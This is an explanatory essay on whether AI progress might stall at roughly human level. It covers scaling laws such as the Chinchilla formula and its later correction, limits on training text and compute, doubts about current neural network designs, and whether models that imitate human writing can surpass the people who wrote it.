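# Would AI progress stall at human level, and would a stall slow deployment?

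## What a plateau at human level means and why it matters for takeoff

A plateau at human level is a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical skilled person and then barely improves, either for years or permanently. Forecasts of very rapid change usually assume instead that machines that match human researchers will help design better machines, which will make better researchers in turn, so that AI soon goes far beyond human level. A plateau would break that sequence, but the owners of existing machines could still copy them and find work for them. How much and how fast things would then change is a separate question from whether machines will ever far surpass humans.

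### The terms

Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but writers set different thresholds for it. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, since current models already are. In *Counting AGIs*, Stewart Hunter and Taylor (2024) require a system that can do, without supervision, virtually anything a human professional can do. The difference matters for a plateau because some professionals can do machine learning research, but the median person can't. If AI stalled at the lower threshold, humans might therefore still have to do AI research themselves, unless the systems happened to be unusually good at it. Systems that stalled at the higher threshold could contribute to the research.

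Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is far above either bar. Genewein and colleagues compare it to tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. An ASI would reliably outperform such a group on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because with unlimited tools they could win by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. A machine as good as a human expert at a broad range of tasks would fall in the wide band between AGI and ASI. To give this scale a theoretical basis, Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score, which averages a system's performance over every task a computer could in principle represent, with more weight on simpler tasks. Intelligence is a continuum on this measure, and nothing in the score itself marks human level as a stopping point.

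A plateau is a period of years or more in which the best systems' abilities barely rise even though developers keep trying to raise them. Friction is anything that slows progress without stopping it. Deployment covers how many copies of AI systems are put to work, how soon, and on what share of tasks. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to either AI far beyond that level or an economy that AI has transformed, and its speed is measured by how long this takes. Discussions of takeoff usually treat these two endpoints together, but during a plateau at human level, AI could still transform the economy without advancing far beyond human level.

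### Growth in ability and growth in use

AI can improve faster or slower than people put it to work. A laboratory could finish a much better model that few firms adopt for years, or firms could spend a decade adopting a model that never improves.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shows both the difference and one of the links. Amodei said the exponential growth of the underlying technology had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. A separate part of the conversation covered diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, and whether slow diffusion is a real obstacle or a comforting excuse. Patel also asked why Anthropic did not buy more computing power if AGI was so near. Amodei answered, according to Fortune (2026), that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

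A stall in AI progress can slow deployment by weakening the case for investment. Developers commit to data centres before they have the revenue to pay for them, partly because they expect the next model to earn more than the last. If the next model is no better, the chips already installed can still run the old one, but the case for building more weakens. A stall also limits where AI can be deployed, because some jobs will need skills or a degree of reliability that the stalled systems lack, and neither more time nor better marketing will change that.

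In a plateau, AI ability stops improving by definition. Deployment would stall only through links like these, and other forces would speed it up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient algorithms cut the computing cost of a given AI task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and slightly under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", in which the mental work today's systems can do becomes a cheap, standard commodity, and they argue that it would happen even if the best systems stopped improving.

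The argument assumes that costs would keep falling during a plateau, which might not happen. Falling costs depend on continued progress in hardware and algorithms, and some of the same people and methods make models both cheaper and better. Whatever stopped the improvements in ability could therefore slow the fall in costs too. The authors also caution that much useful work may require larger and more expensive models, and that in contests such as cyber-defence both sides may spend the savings on more AI. Still, the trend would matter even if it lasted only five years, because costs would fall about a thousandfold in that time.

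### Where the two kinds of plateau come from

Connor Stewart Hunter and Will Taylor wrote *Counting AGIs* for a course on AI governance and posted it on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Their main subject was how many AGIs the makers of the first one could run, not plateaus. They divided the available computing power by the amount a single AGI needs, and their estimates ranged from the work of tens of thousands of human professionals to that of hundreds of millions.

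A plateau came in because it affects how long such a number stays relevant. By their account, somewhere between thousands and tens of thousands of human researchers drive current progress in AI. If developers could assign at least that many AGIs to the same research, progress should speed up a great deal, and each improvement would make the AI researchers better. This is recursive improvement, and in a world where it took hold the first generation of AGIs would soon be obsolete and a count of them would be of passing interest. If it did not take hold, the size of that first generation would largely settle how much society changed. So the authors needed reasons to think that abilities might stay flat for some time after AGI, and they offered five:

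- a plateau, in which development stalls unexpectedly at around human level;
- a pause, in which governments restrict frontier development, perhaps because a human-level system finally alarms them;
- a collapse of the semiconductor supply chain, for instance through a war between China and Taiwan;
- abstention, in which developers hold back because of their own safety commitments;
- windup, the months of processing and possibly hundreds of billions of dollars that a new training run may take.

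They named the resulting period an "AI coldsnap" and judged it "a distinct possibility, even if not clearly a probable outcome".

*Counting AGIs* presents all five as obstacles to further improvement, but some of them would also slow deployment. A collapse in chip production would directly cap the number of copies, because there would be few new machines to run them on. A plateau has no such direct effect. As one reader objected in the comments under the post, a company with a stalled AGI could still buy more computers and run more copies. The post also allows that developers might keep training during a plateau to make an AGI of the same ability cheaper to run, which would also add copies. It describes a coldsnap as a time when AGI transforms society "at a fixed scale", which fits a chip shortage much better than a plateau.

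Stewart Hunter and Taylor divide plateaus by cause. An architecture-specific plateau comes from the limits of present methods. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and computing power, would stop holding, and getting past AGI would take something outside deep learning, the family of techniques that trains many-layered neural networks on data. This kind of plateau ends when somebody finds a better method. A fundamental plateau belongs, in their words, "to the nature of machine intelligence", and no change of method would end it. The idea is easily extended to a related case, in which machines could become much more intelligent than people but achieve little more because the world limits what intelligence can do. The economic effects of the two cases would look much alike.

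The post gives this division two sentences and does not argue that either kind is likely, but it does describe one way an architecture-specific plateau could arise. The last stretch of building an AGI may be the hardest, so the first products may be only 90 to 95 percent general. Frontier science is among the most demanding things people do, and it could easily fall within the missing 5 to 10 percent. Firms could then use the systems across most of the economy, even though the systems couldn't do the research needed to improve them. Progress would stop near human level without any law of nature requiring it, and the stop would barely affect deployment. These systems would, however, fall slightly short of AGI as the post's authors define it.

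### How developers make current models

Whether a stall would be architecture-specific depends on how present methods work. Developers begin with pretraining. They train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of mostly human writing. Each error is used to slightly adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. To predict text well, the network has to learn much of what the writers knew.

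Further training turns this predictor into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it to follow instructions and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks are now synthetic, meaning that developers generate them for training. According to Genewein and colleagues, the stages after general pretraining have over the past year begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more. The parameters stay fixed after training ends.

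A model can still do better by computing more while it answers. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or make several attempts and have a procedure pick the best. Developers also connect models to search engines, stored documents and other software. Genewein and colleagues report that the gains from extra computation while answering level off fairly quickly for today's models.

Each part of the recipe has a limitation that might stall progress. Pretraining depends on a stock of human text that grows slowly, reinforcement learning needs someone or something that can score the result, and a model with fixed parameters does not learn a job by doing it. Genewein and colleagues describe a relatively broad consensus that the current recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI. Researchers are trying to add the missing abilities, including much longer working memory, learning that continues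 after release, and sound decision-making in changing environments.

The DeepMind paper calls such additions evolutions of the current paradigm and reserves "paradigm shift" for something like an entirely new architecture or training procedure. This distinction helps make the idea of an architecture-specific plateau more precise. If evolutions are enough for progress to continue, the delay may be too short to count as a plateau. If progress needs a paradigm shift, the stop could last a long time, and nobody can say how long. The paper considers the effects of true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict.

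### Plateau or friction

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could obstruct progress from AGI to superintelligence. Suitable training data may run short. The money, chips and energy needed for larger systems may not grow fast enough. Current types of neural networks may prove inadequate, and research may become harder as the easy discoveries run out. Systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones, a hypothesis the authors call the abstraction barrier. Developers may lack tests that can measure general ability beyond human level. Finally, governments or an angry public may deliberately slow the work.

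For each obstacle the authors also name something that might overcome it, such as synthetic data for the shortage of text. They then concede that it is hard to say which obstacles would stop progress for a number of years or more, and which would only slow it. They lean towards friction in some cases. They doubt, for example, that research getting harder would count for much once hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers were at work. But they present the whole list as a set of open research questions. (They call any obstacle that halts progress for years a "fundamental" limitation, which is a weaker sense of the word than the one in *Counting AGIs*. A shortage of data could be fundamental in their sense and still disappear with a better method.)

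The admission reflects more than caution, because two processes work against each other. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year on the authors' conservative estimate, but each further advance may take more effort than the one before. The long-run result depends on the difference between two growth rates, which is hard to measure in the early years, when progress that is about to slow can look much like progress that is about to speed up.

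### What divides the views

People who take a plateau seriously disagree about its cause. Some blame current methods, some blame the human-generated data that models learn from, and others suspect a limit on intelligence or on what it can accomplish. Much depends on which explanation is right, because a new technique could fix a shortage but not remove a limit of that kind.

Any of these causes must also explain why progress would stop at human level. It could stop well below that level or well above it, so stopping there looks like a coincidence unless something links AI's abilities to ours. Genewein and colleagues think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely to stall before AGI or pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence than to stall at human level.

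People also disagree about how long a plateau would last, which depends partly on whether human-level machines could find a way past it themselves. If the machines stopped getting better, recursive improvement would slow. The number of working copies and the pace of adoption might slow too, depending on how tightly money and missing abilities tie deployment to progress in capabilities.

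## The view that present methods run out near human level

Developers have improved language models by making them larger and training them on more text, but each further gain has needed many times more of both. The best models already do many tasks about as well as people, and on recent trends developers will have used up the public stock of human text by around the end of this decade. If developers ran short of the main inputs while models were near human level, progress could stall there even if nothing about human level were special. Some researchers also argue that the networks themselves are poorly suited to parts of human thought, in which case more text and chips would not be enough even if developers could get them.

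### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, the smallest with 70 million parameters and the largest with over 16 billion, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) They then fitted a formula to the results. It takes its popular name from Chinchilla, a larger model that they built to test their conclusions:

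L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token, the error is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The constants A and B set the size of these terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain if N and D grew without limit.

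Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens takes 100 times the compute.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times larger in both |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
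| Training tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Compute (operations) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| Size penalty, A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Data penalty, B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

A hundredfold increase in compute therefore halves the part of the loss that developers can reduce, from about 0.25 to 0.12. Halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase, with 7 trillion parameters and 140 trillion tokens, which is the mathematical basis for the worry about diminishing returns. The first increase raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from about 14 percent to 16 percent, and further increases could never raise it above about 18 percent.

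The constants later needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The 2022 constants fitted the recovered data poorly. The 2022 paper had rounded them too heavily, and its fitting program had stopped before finding the best values, which the original team confirmed. The new estimates were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the same hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89 and removes slightly more than half of the reducible part. But the floor is now 1.82, so the loss of 1.81 that the 2022 constants predict for the larger model is impossible under the new fit, even though both fits use largely the same experiments.

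The practical advice still held after the correction: developers with more compute should increase parameters and tokens in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and confirmed this advice. The formula is more reliable for dividing a compute budget than for forecasting results at much larger scales.

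### Why the formula does not locate human level

The floor, E, measures how unpredictable text is, not human performance, even though people wrote the text. Someone who has written "for dinner we had" could continue with any of a hundred dishes, and no predictor, however intelligent, could be sure which. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore identify E with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor. No other point on the loss scale marks human level either, because they fitted the formula only to models and did not measure people.

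The loss also varies with the kind of text. On one standard collection, Chinchilla's loss was about 0.34 bits per byte for program code and 0.87 for film subtitles. Code is easier to predict because it is more repetitive and follows stricter rules, so the difference does not mean that the model was more than twice as good at programming as at following a conversation.

Majumdar (2026) generalizes the point in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. In his analysis, the floor is the uncertainty about the right output that remains once the input is known, so it depends on the task and is the same for every architecture. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input resolves, without reference to human skill. The ceiling is 100 percent for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, so the theory sets no limit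 short of perfection on mathematics and programming, which matter a great deal to AI research. The ceiling is lower for creative writing, because readers disagree about what is good. Some tasks fall short only because the input leaves out relevant facts, and a search engine or a better description of the problem can raise their ceiling.

A plateau near human level therefore needs a cause outside the formula. Text or compute might run short just as models reach that level. Progress could also stall there because models learn to imitate data that humans produced, but that is a separate argument.

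### If the curve bends

People who say that scaling laws will break down can mean that loss will stop falling as the laws predict, that the laws will hold but developers will run short of text or compute, or that loss will keep falling while useful abilities stop improving. Each claim needs different evidence, and each problem would have a different remedy.

There were hints of a bend from the start. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curvature in their own results, so that projections from their smallest models differed from projections from larger ones, and they left the matter to future work. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for bends, which they call breaks. With a single break it is:

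y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

In this formula, y is a measure of error and x is whatever developers are increasing, such as compute or data. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the overall scale, d is the value of x at which the break occurs, and f sets how gradual the break is. Well before the break, the last bracket is close to 1 and the reducible error, y − a, shrinks as x^(−c₀). Well after it, the reducible error shrinks as x^(−(c₀+c₁)). Progress therefore speeds up at the break if c₁ is positive and slows down if c₁ is negative. If c₁ equals −c₀, there is a plateau, and increasing x well past the break no longer reduces the error.

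In tests against four simpler formulas, the broken law, with as many breaks as were needed to fit the data, gave the best extrapolations on 69 percent of image-classification tasks and 75 percent of language tasks. However, it had trouble with sharp breaks. When Caballero and colleagues trained networks to add four-digit numbers, performance began to improve much faster once the training set reached about 415 examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only with results from training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the break. If a sharp break cannot be predicted from earlier results, a sudden stall could be as hard to foresee as this sudden improvement.

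Even without a break, long-range forecasts from these curves are very imprecise. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training results and looked for versions of the Chinchilla formula that matched the data at least as well as the one chosen by the standard fitting procedure. When they extended these versions to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between versions by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Careless fitting accounts for some of the spread, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by between 2 and 180 percent. But on artificial data, the required compute still differed by a factor of 75 between two versions that were both within 1 percent of the best fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla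 formula described the original experiments well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted ones grew.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. At that rate, a 14-fold disagreement equals about two years of growth, and a 146-fold disagreement about three and a half. A few disappointing models would therefore be weak evidence that a scaling law had failed, since their results might fall within the range of forecasts that the earlier data allowed. For the same reason, a good fit to past models gives little assurance about how models several hundred times larger will perform.

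### If the text runs out

Developers could also run short of inputs even if the formula held perfectly. Public human text is the clearest case. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) estimates the stock of this text from the size of the indexed web. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion pages, the average page at about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token at about four bytes. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, it estimates a total of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. By its estimate, developers could use only 10 to 40 percent of this text without hurting performance. However, training on the same text several times can be worth as much as having three to five times more of it. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion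 tokens.

The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If the trend continues, they will match the effective stock in about 2028, with an uncertainty range of 2026 to 2032. The date will be earlier if developers train small models on more text than the formula gives, which many do because small models are cheaper to run. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) gives the same stock and central date, with 2026 as the early possibility, but it takes these numbers from previous estimates and so adds no independent support.

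In the worked example, each halving of the reducible loss takes about ten times as much text. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the first halving needs 14 trillion and the second 140 trillion, both of which the stock can supply. A third would need 1,400 trillion, more than three times what is available. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including pages that search engines do not reach, holds 3,100 trillion tokens. That is about six times the indexed web, which would allow only two more years of growth at the historical rate.

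Once the text ran out, developers could still build larger networks, but the data penalty would not shrink. With 400 trillion tokens, it would be about 0.03 under the 2022 constants and 0.01 under the corrected ones. The Chinchilla formula adds the data penalty to the penalty for limited network size, so a larger network always reduces the total a little. Majumdar derives a version in which only the larger penalty counts, so a larger network does not help once data is the scarcer resource.

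Experts have taken the possibility seriously without thinking it likely. Villalobos and colleagues cite Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10 percent chance that a lack of data would make scaling stagnate.

### If compute takes longer to build

Compute may become slower to acquire, though it can't run out in the same way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, argued this using figures up to mid-2025. It focused on lead time, the interval between planning a new AI model and deploying it. A developer can rent a few million dollars' worth of chips with almost no delay, but buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion project usually needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years. A project of $10 billion to $30 billion may also need a power plant, which brings the total to two to three years. At around $300 billion, the world would need new chip factories,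 which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in project cost adds about a year.

Epoch AI thinks investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once, though this could avoid repeated delays, because the returns are too uncertain. They are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next one, so longer lead times also postpone every later decision. In 2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. That trend would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the lengthening delays would push it to around 2035, reducing average growth to about 1.5-fold a year. At that pace, the hundredfold increase in the worked example would take about 11 years instead of six, if nothing else improved.

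Developers and governments can shorten the delays. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a determined government could speed up construction. Training runs can also grow faster than the total stock of compute for a year or two if developers devote a larger share of it to training. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown. This would be friction, because compute would keep growing. But a slowdown at about the same time as the shortage of text could make a plateau more likely, since developers would have less compute with which to search for a replacement for the text.

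### If the loss falls but abilities do not

The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so it is only loosely connected to what a model can do. Further reductions could disappoint if they came mostly from predicting trivia, but small reductions can also bring large benefits. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model that had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. The difference in their losses, calculated from the formula, is about 0.06 with the 2022 constants and 0.03 with the corrected ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent and beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points. A data penalty of 0.01 to 0.03 could therefore reduce ability more than its size suggests, although nobody knows how much difference 0.01 of loss will make at larger scales.

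Ability may also rise in steps. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which this happens. In it, a language model learns concepts from texts, and these help it acquire skills arranged in levels, with each advanced skill requiring simpler ones below it. The language model can combine two skills if they have occurred together often enough in its training text, and advanced skills must occur together more often. A small language model can combine only scattered pairs of skills at a given level. As the language model and its training set grow past a threshold, most of the skills at that level quickly join into one large network, and the ability to combine them jumps.

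On a task that draws on skills from several levels, performance improves when the simpler skills connect, stays flat until the model is large enough for the next level, and then improves again. During the plateau, the model is still learning the concepts needed for the next jump. A plateau in accuracy could therefore come just before further progress, and the theory allows for several in a row.

Nayak and Varshney show that such steps follow from particular assumptions about how skills depend on one another. They do not show that today's systems have another step ahead, and even if one exists, reaching it could take more text or compute than developers can obtain. Their theory does imply that a flat score on a hard test is poor evidence that a method is exhausted, particularly if the loss is still falling.

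### Doubts about the networks themselves

Some researchers think that present systems lack something that scaling will not supply, and they consider limits on text and compute secondary. The most widely quoted evidence for this view is a survey in a report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Live Science reported, in *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, that 76 percent of the 475 researchers who responded thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up large language models would achieve AGI. The survey question actually covered current AI approaches in general, not only large language models.

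The survey records the opinions of a particular group at a particular time. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67 percent of respondents worked in academia and 53 percent were from North America, and the 24 researchers on the panel behind the report worked on it between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Live Science mentioned at the time that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had not appeared; the company released it in August 2025. Genewein and colleagues list much stronger results from 2026, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them verified by a proof-checking program. Some respondents may have changed their minds since the survey.

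The question is also not quite about a plateau at human level. Someone who thinks scaling can't reach AGI expects it to stall below that level, possibly far below. And many researchers doubt that scaling is enough but expect developers to add whatever is missing.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who helped organise the report, told Live Science that present approaches all train large feedforward circuits, which pass an input through a fixed series of layers without looping back. He said such circuits are a bad way to represent many concepts. For example, a short program with a loop can add numbers of any length, but a circuit without loops needs more parts for longer numbers. Russell concluded that circuits must be enormous to capture such concepts even approximately, and compared the result to "a glorified lookup table" that would need vast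 amounts of data and still have gaps. He cited as evidence Go programs that play at a supposedly superhuman level but that ordinary human players can easily beat. He also thought that the gains from scaling had been incremental and expensive since soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

If Russell is right, the plateau is specific to current architectures, and a system that represented concepts as programs could escape it. The respondents saw promise in probabilistic programming, which expresses knowledge as programs that handle uncertainty.

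Writing out a chain of reasoning before answering partly meets the objection. The network reads everything it has written so far to produce each token, so the system as a whole contains a loop. It can carry out a procedure one step at a time, as a person does long addition on paper, or it can write a program and run it. Russell's point still applies to each step and to whatever the network failed to learn in training. Developers also cannot rely on ever longer chains, because the gains soon level off.

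### Extending the method

The broader reply to the case for a plateau is that developers have kept changing their methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold a year, and possibly sixfold for recent models. Most of this reduction came from many small changes, and only a little from breakthroughs like the transformer. At threefold a year, better algorithms alone would have the same effect after about four years as a hundredfold increase in compute.

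In *The Race to Efficiency*, Lu (2025) examines how such gains affect diminishing returns. He assumes that the loss falls as a power of total compute, with an exponent of 0.048, and calculates how long it would take to reduce it by about a third. With no gains in efficiency, that would require around 3,000 times the compute. If efficiency doubled every two years, it would take about 20 years, and if it doubled every six months, about six. The threefold yearly gain from algorithms, combined with the roughly 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware that Genewein and colleagues report, is close to the fastest of these rates.

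Lu's calculation shows how much depends on steady improvements in efficiency, but it is too optimistic about how far loss can fall. He ignores the minimum loss that the Chinchilla formula gives for ordinary text, which is 1.69 or 1.82 per token, and his target of 0.68 is far below it. Cheaper compute also does not supply more training text, though the new algorithms might let models learn more from each token.

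Developers can have models write new training data, but *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* warns that synthetic text is less varied than human writing, which makes it less useful for training general-purpose models. Errors may also build up when models learn from the output of other models, especially if nothing checks that output. If a model attempts a thousand proofs and a proof-checking program throws out the wrong ones, the remaining proofs may contain something that the model couldn't reliably produce before. Reinforcement learning works on the same principle, since the score for each attempt gives the model new information. Genewein and colleagues think that developers may overcome the data shortage relatively smoothly in this way, by training models on the models' own interactions with simulations and the real world.

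When reinforcement learning took up only a small share of the training budget, developers could expand it much faster than the budget itself. The later stages of training now use as much compute as pretraining or more, so that source of rapid growth is mostly gone, and further increases will have to come from larger budgets or greater efficiency. Developers can often score results reliably in mathematics and programming, but not in much of law, management and writing, and real-world feedback can be slow and expensive. Genewein and colleagues themselves consider it possible that the current paradigm will reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

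If present methods run out, they will probably do so at different times in different kinds of work. Progress might stop first in work that only people can judge, and continue for years where a machine can check the answer.

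## The view that learning from human work caps machines at human level

Some researchers think AI progress might stall near human level because models learn from people. Today's models learn from what people have written, using concepts that people invented, and much of their later training depends on scores that people set. If a learner can't go far beyond what people teach it, its abilities should level off as it catches up with them, however much compute it has. A shortage of text or chips, by contrast, would stop progress near human level only by coincidence.

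### Imitation

Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever the writer wrote next, good or bad. Suppose the text records a chess game in which one player is about to blunder. A model that predicts the blunder has a lower loss than one that predicts the best move, so training pushes the model towards the player's standard. Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues (2025), in *Generalising from Self-Produced Data*, conclude more generally that reliance on human data limits current reasoning models to the highest level of human expertise in each field.

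However, predicting a text can be harder than writing it. The online post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives the example of a list in which each entry is the product of two primes, followed by the primes. A person can write the entry "8,633, 89, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but factoring the product can be impractical. Similarly, a scientist can copy a measurement from an instrument into a paper, while a model has to work out how the experiment went. A perfect predictor of human text would therefore be far more capable than the people who wrote it.

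Real models are not perfect predictors, and they gain little from learning to predict lists of factored numbers, which are a tiny part of human writing. In an April 2023 reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a model trained to predict human writing would, in the limit, become much smarter than a human. But he pointed out that the training objective alone does not determine how a model does its most useful thinking. It may reproduce the steps a person would write down, in which case its skill depends on theirs. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before models came close to the limit, so what they can do before then is an empirical question.

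### What imitators have achieved

Chess is a good test because ratings measure both the players and the model. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. They trained three models, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models were not explicitly taught the rules and saw only the list of moves so far, not the board. The researchers measured each model's rating in 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at several difficulty settings.

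A model can beat its sources in this experiment by favoring the moves they choose most often. Suppose 40 percent of players choose the best move in a position and the others divide equally among six worse moves. A model that picks moves in proportion to these frequencies will find the best move 40 percent of the time, but if it always picks the most popular move, it will find the best one every time. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the learned frequencies, and near 0 it almost always takes the most likely option. At 0.5, the standard formula squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the best move's share from 40 to 73 percent.

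Zhang and colleagues proved that a model at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of its sources if every source contributes equally to every kind of position. But at a temperature close to 0, their models trained on chess players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Most of the gain came from a few important positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A low temperature works like a vote among the players. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and they make different mistakes, so the vote removes many of the errors.

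The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' choices were too similar for a vote to help much, and they found less variety in the stronger group's moves. A weak player may resemble a strong player who makes random errors, which a vote can cancel out, but a vote cannot supply an idea that hardly any of the players have. The network itself may also have been close to its limit, since it had only 50 million parameters and none of the three models got much beyond 1500.

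Voting is only one way to combine what people know. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large collection of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts different parts of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. In one experiment, each expert was right about 20 percent of the facts, and their errors were unrelated. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly.

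Real people often share the same misconceptions, so a vote among them can give the wrong answer. A model can still do well if experts write mostly about what they know, because the correct answer then appears more often in the training text. In a second experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts, but the model's accuracy was almost perfect when there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects.

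The hardest test required answers that no expert knew. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another who founded that town, and the model had to name the founder of the person's birthplace. It answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a method based on simple patterns. When the model first wrote out the intermediate step, here the name of the town, its accuracy rose above 60 percent.

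These experiments show that an imitator can surpass the people it imitates, but they don't rule out a ceiling. In each experiment, every piece of the answer was already known to someone. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover "skill discovery", and Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. A pure imitator could therefore know more than any person and make fewer mistakes, but still lack any basic skill or idea that nobody has written down. If AI stalled there, it would be well above a typical skilled person in some ways, and "human level" would mean the level of people's combined knowledge.

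### The abstraction barrier

A machine could achieve a lot by combining existing ideas, but science has also depended on new ones. Genewein and colleagues credit their co-author Alexander Lerchner with the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. People formed concepts such as force by observing the world, proposing explanations and testing them, while models learn the finished concepts from people. If the hypothesis is right, models have improved quickly on tests because they are learning knowledge that people have already defined and can check. Their progress should slow once they have learned all of it, and they would then exceed us only in speed and memory.

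The main support for this view is a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but the text included only the science known before Isaac Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

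They are probably right about the outcome, but it would not show that the model was worse than a person at forming concepts. No scientist before Newton could have reached quantum mechanics either. Physicists developed the theory to explain measurements of light and atoms that nobody had yet made in Newton's time, and neither a person nor a model can infer those results from text that lacks them. A fairer test would be whether the model could take Newton's own step and explain Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion with a single law of gravitation. Kepler had published his laws decades earlier, so they would be in the training text. If the model failed, it would have done no worse than almost every astronomer of the period. An inability to form great new concepts would thus put the cap at the level of an ordinary good scientist, not below it.

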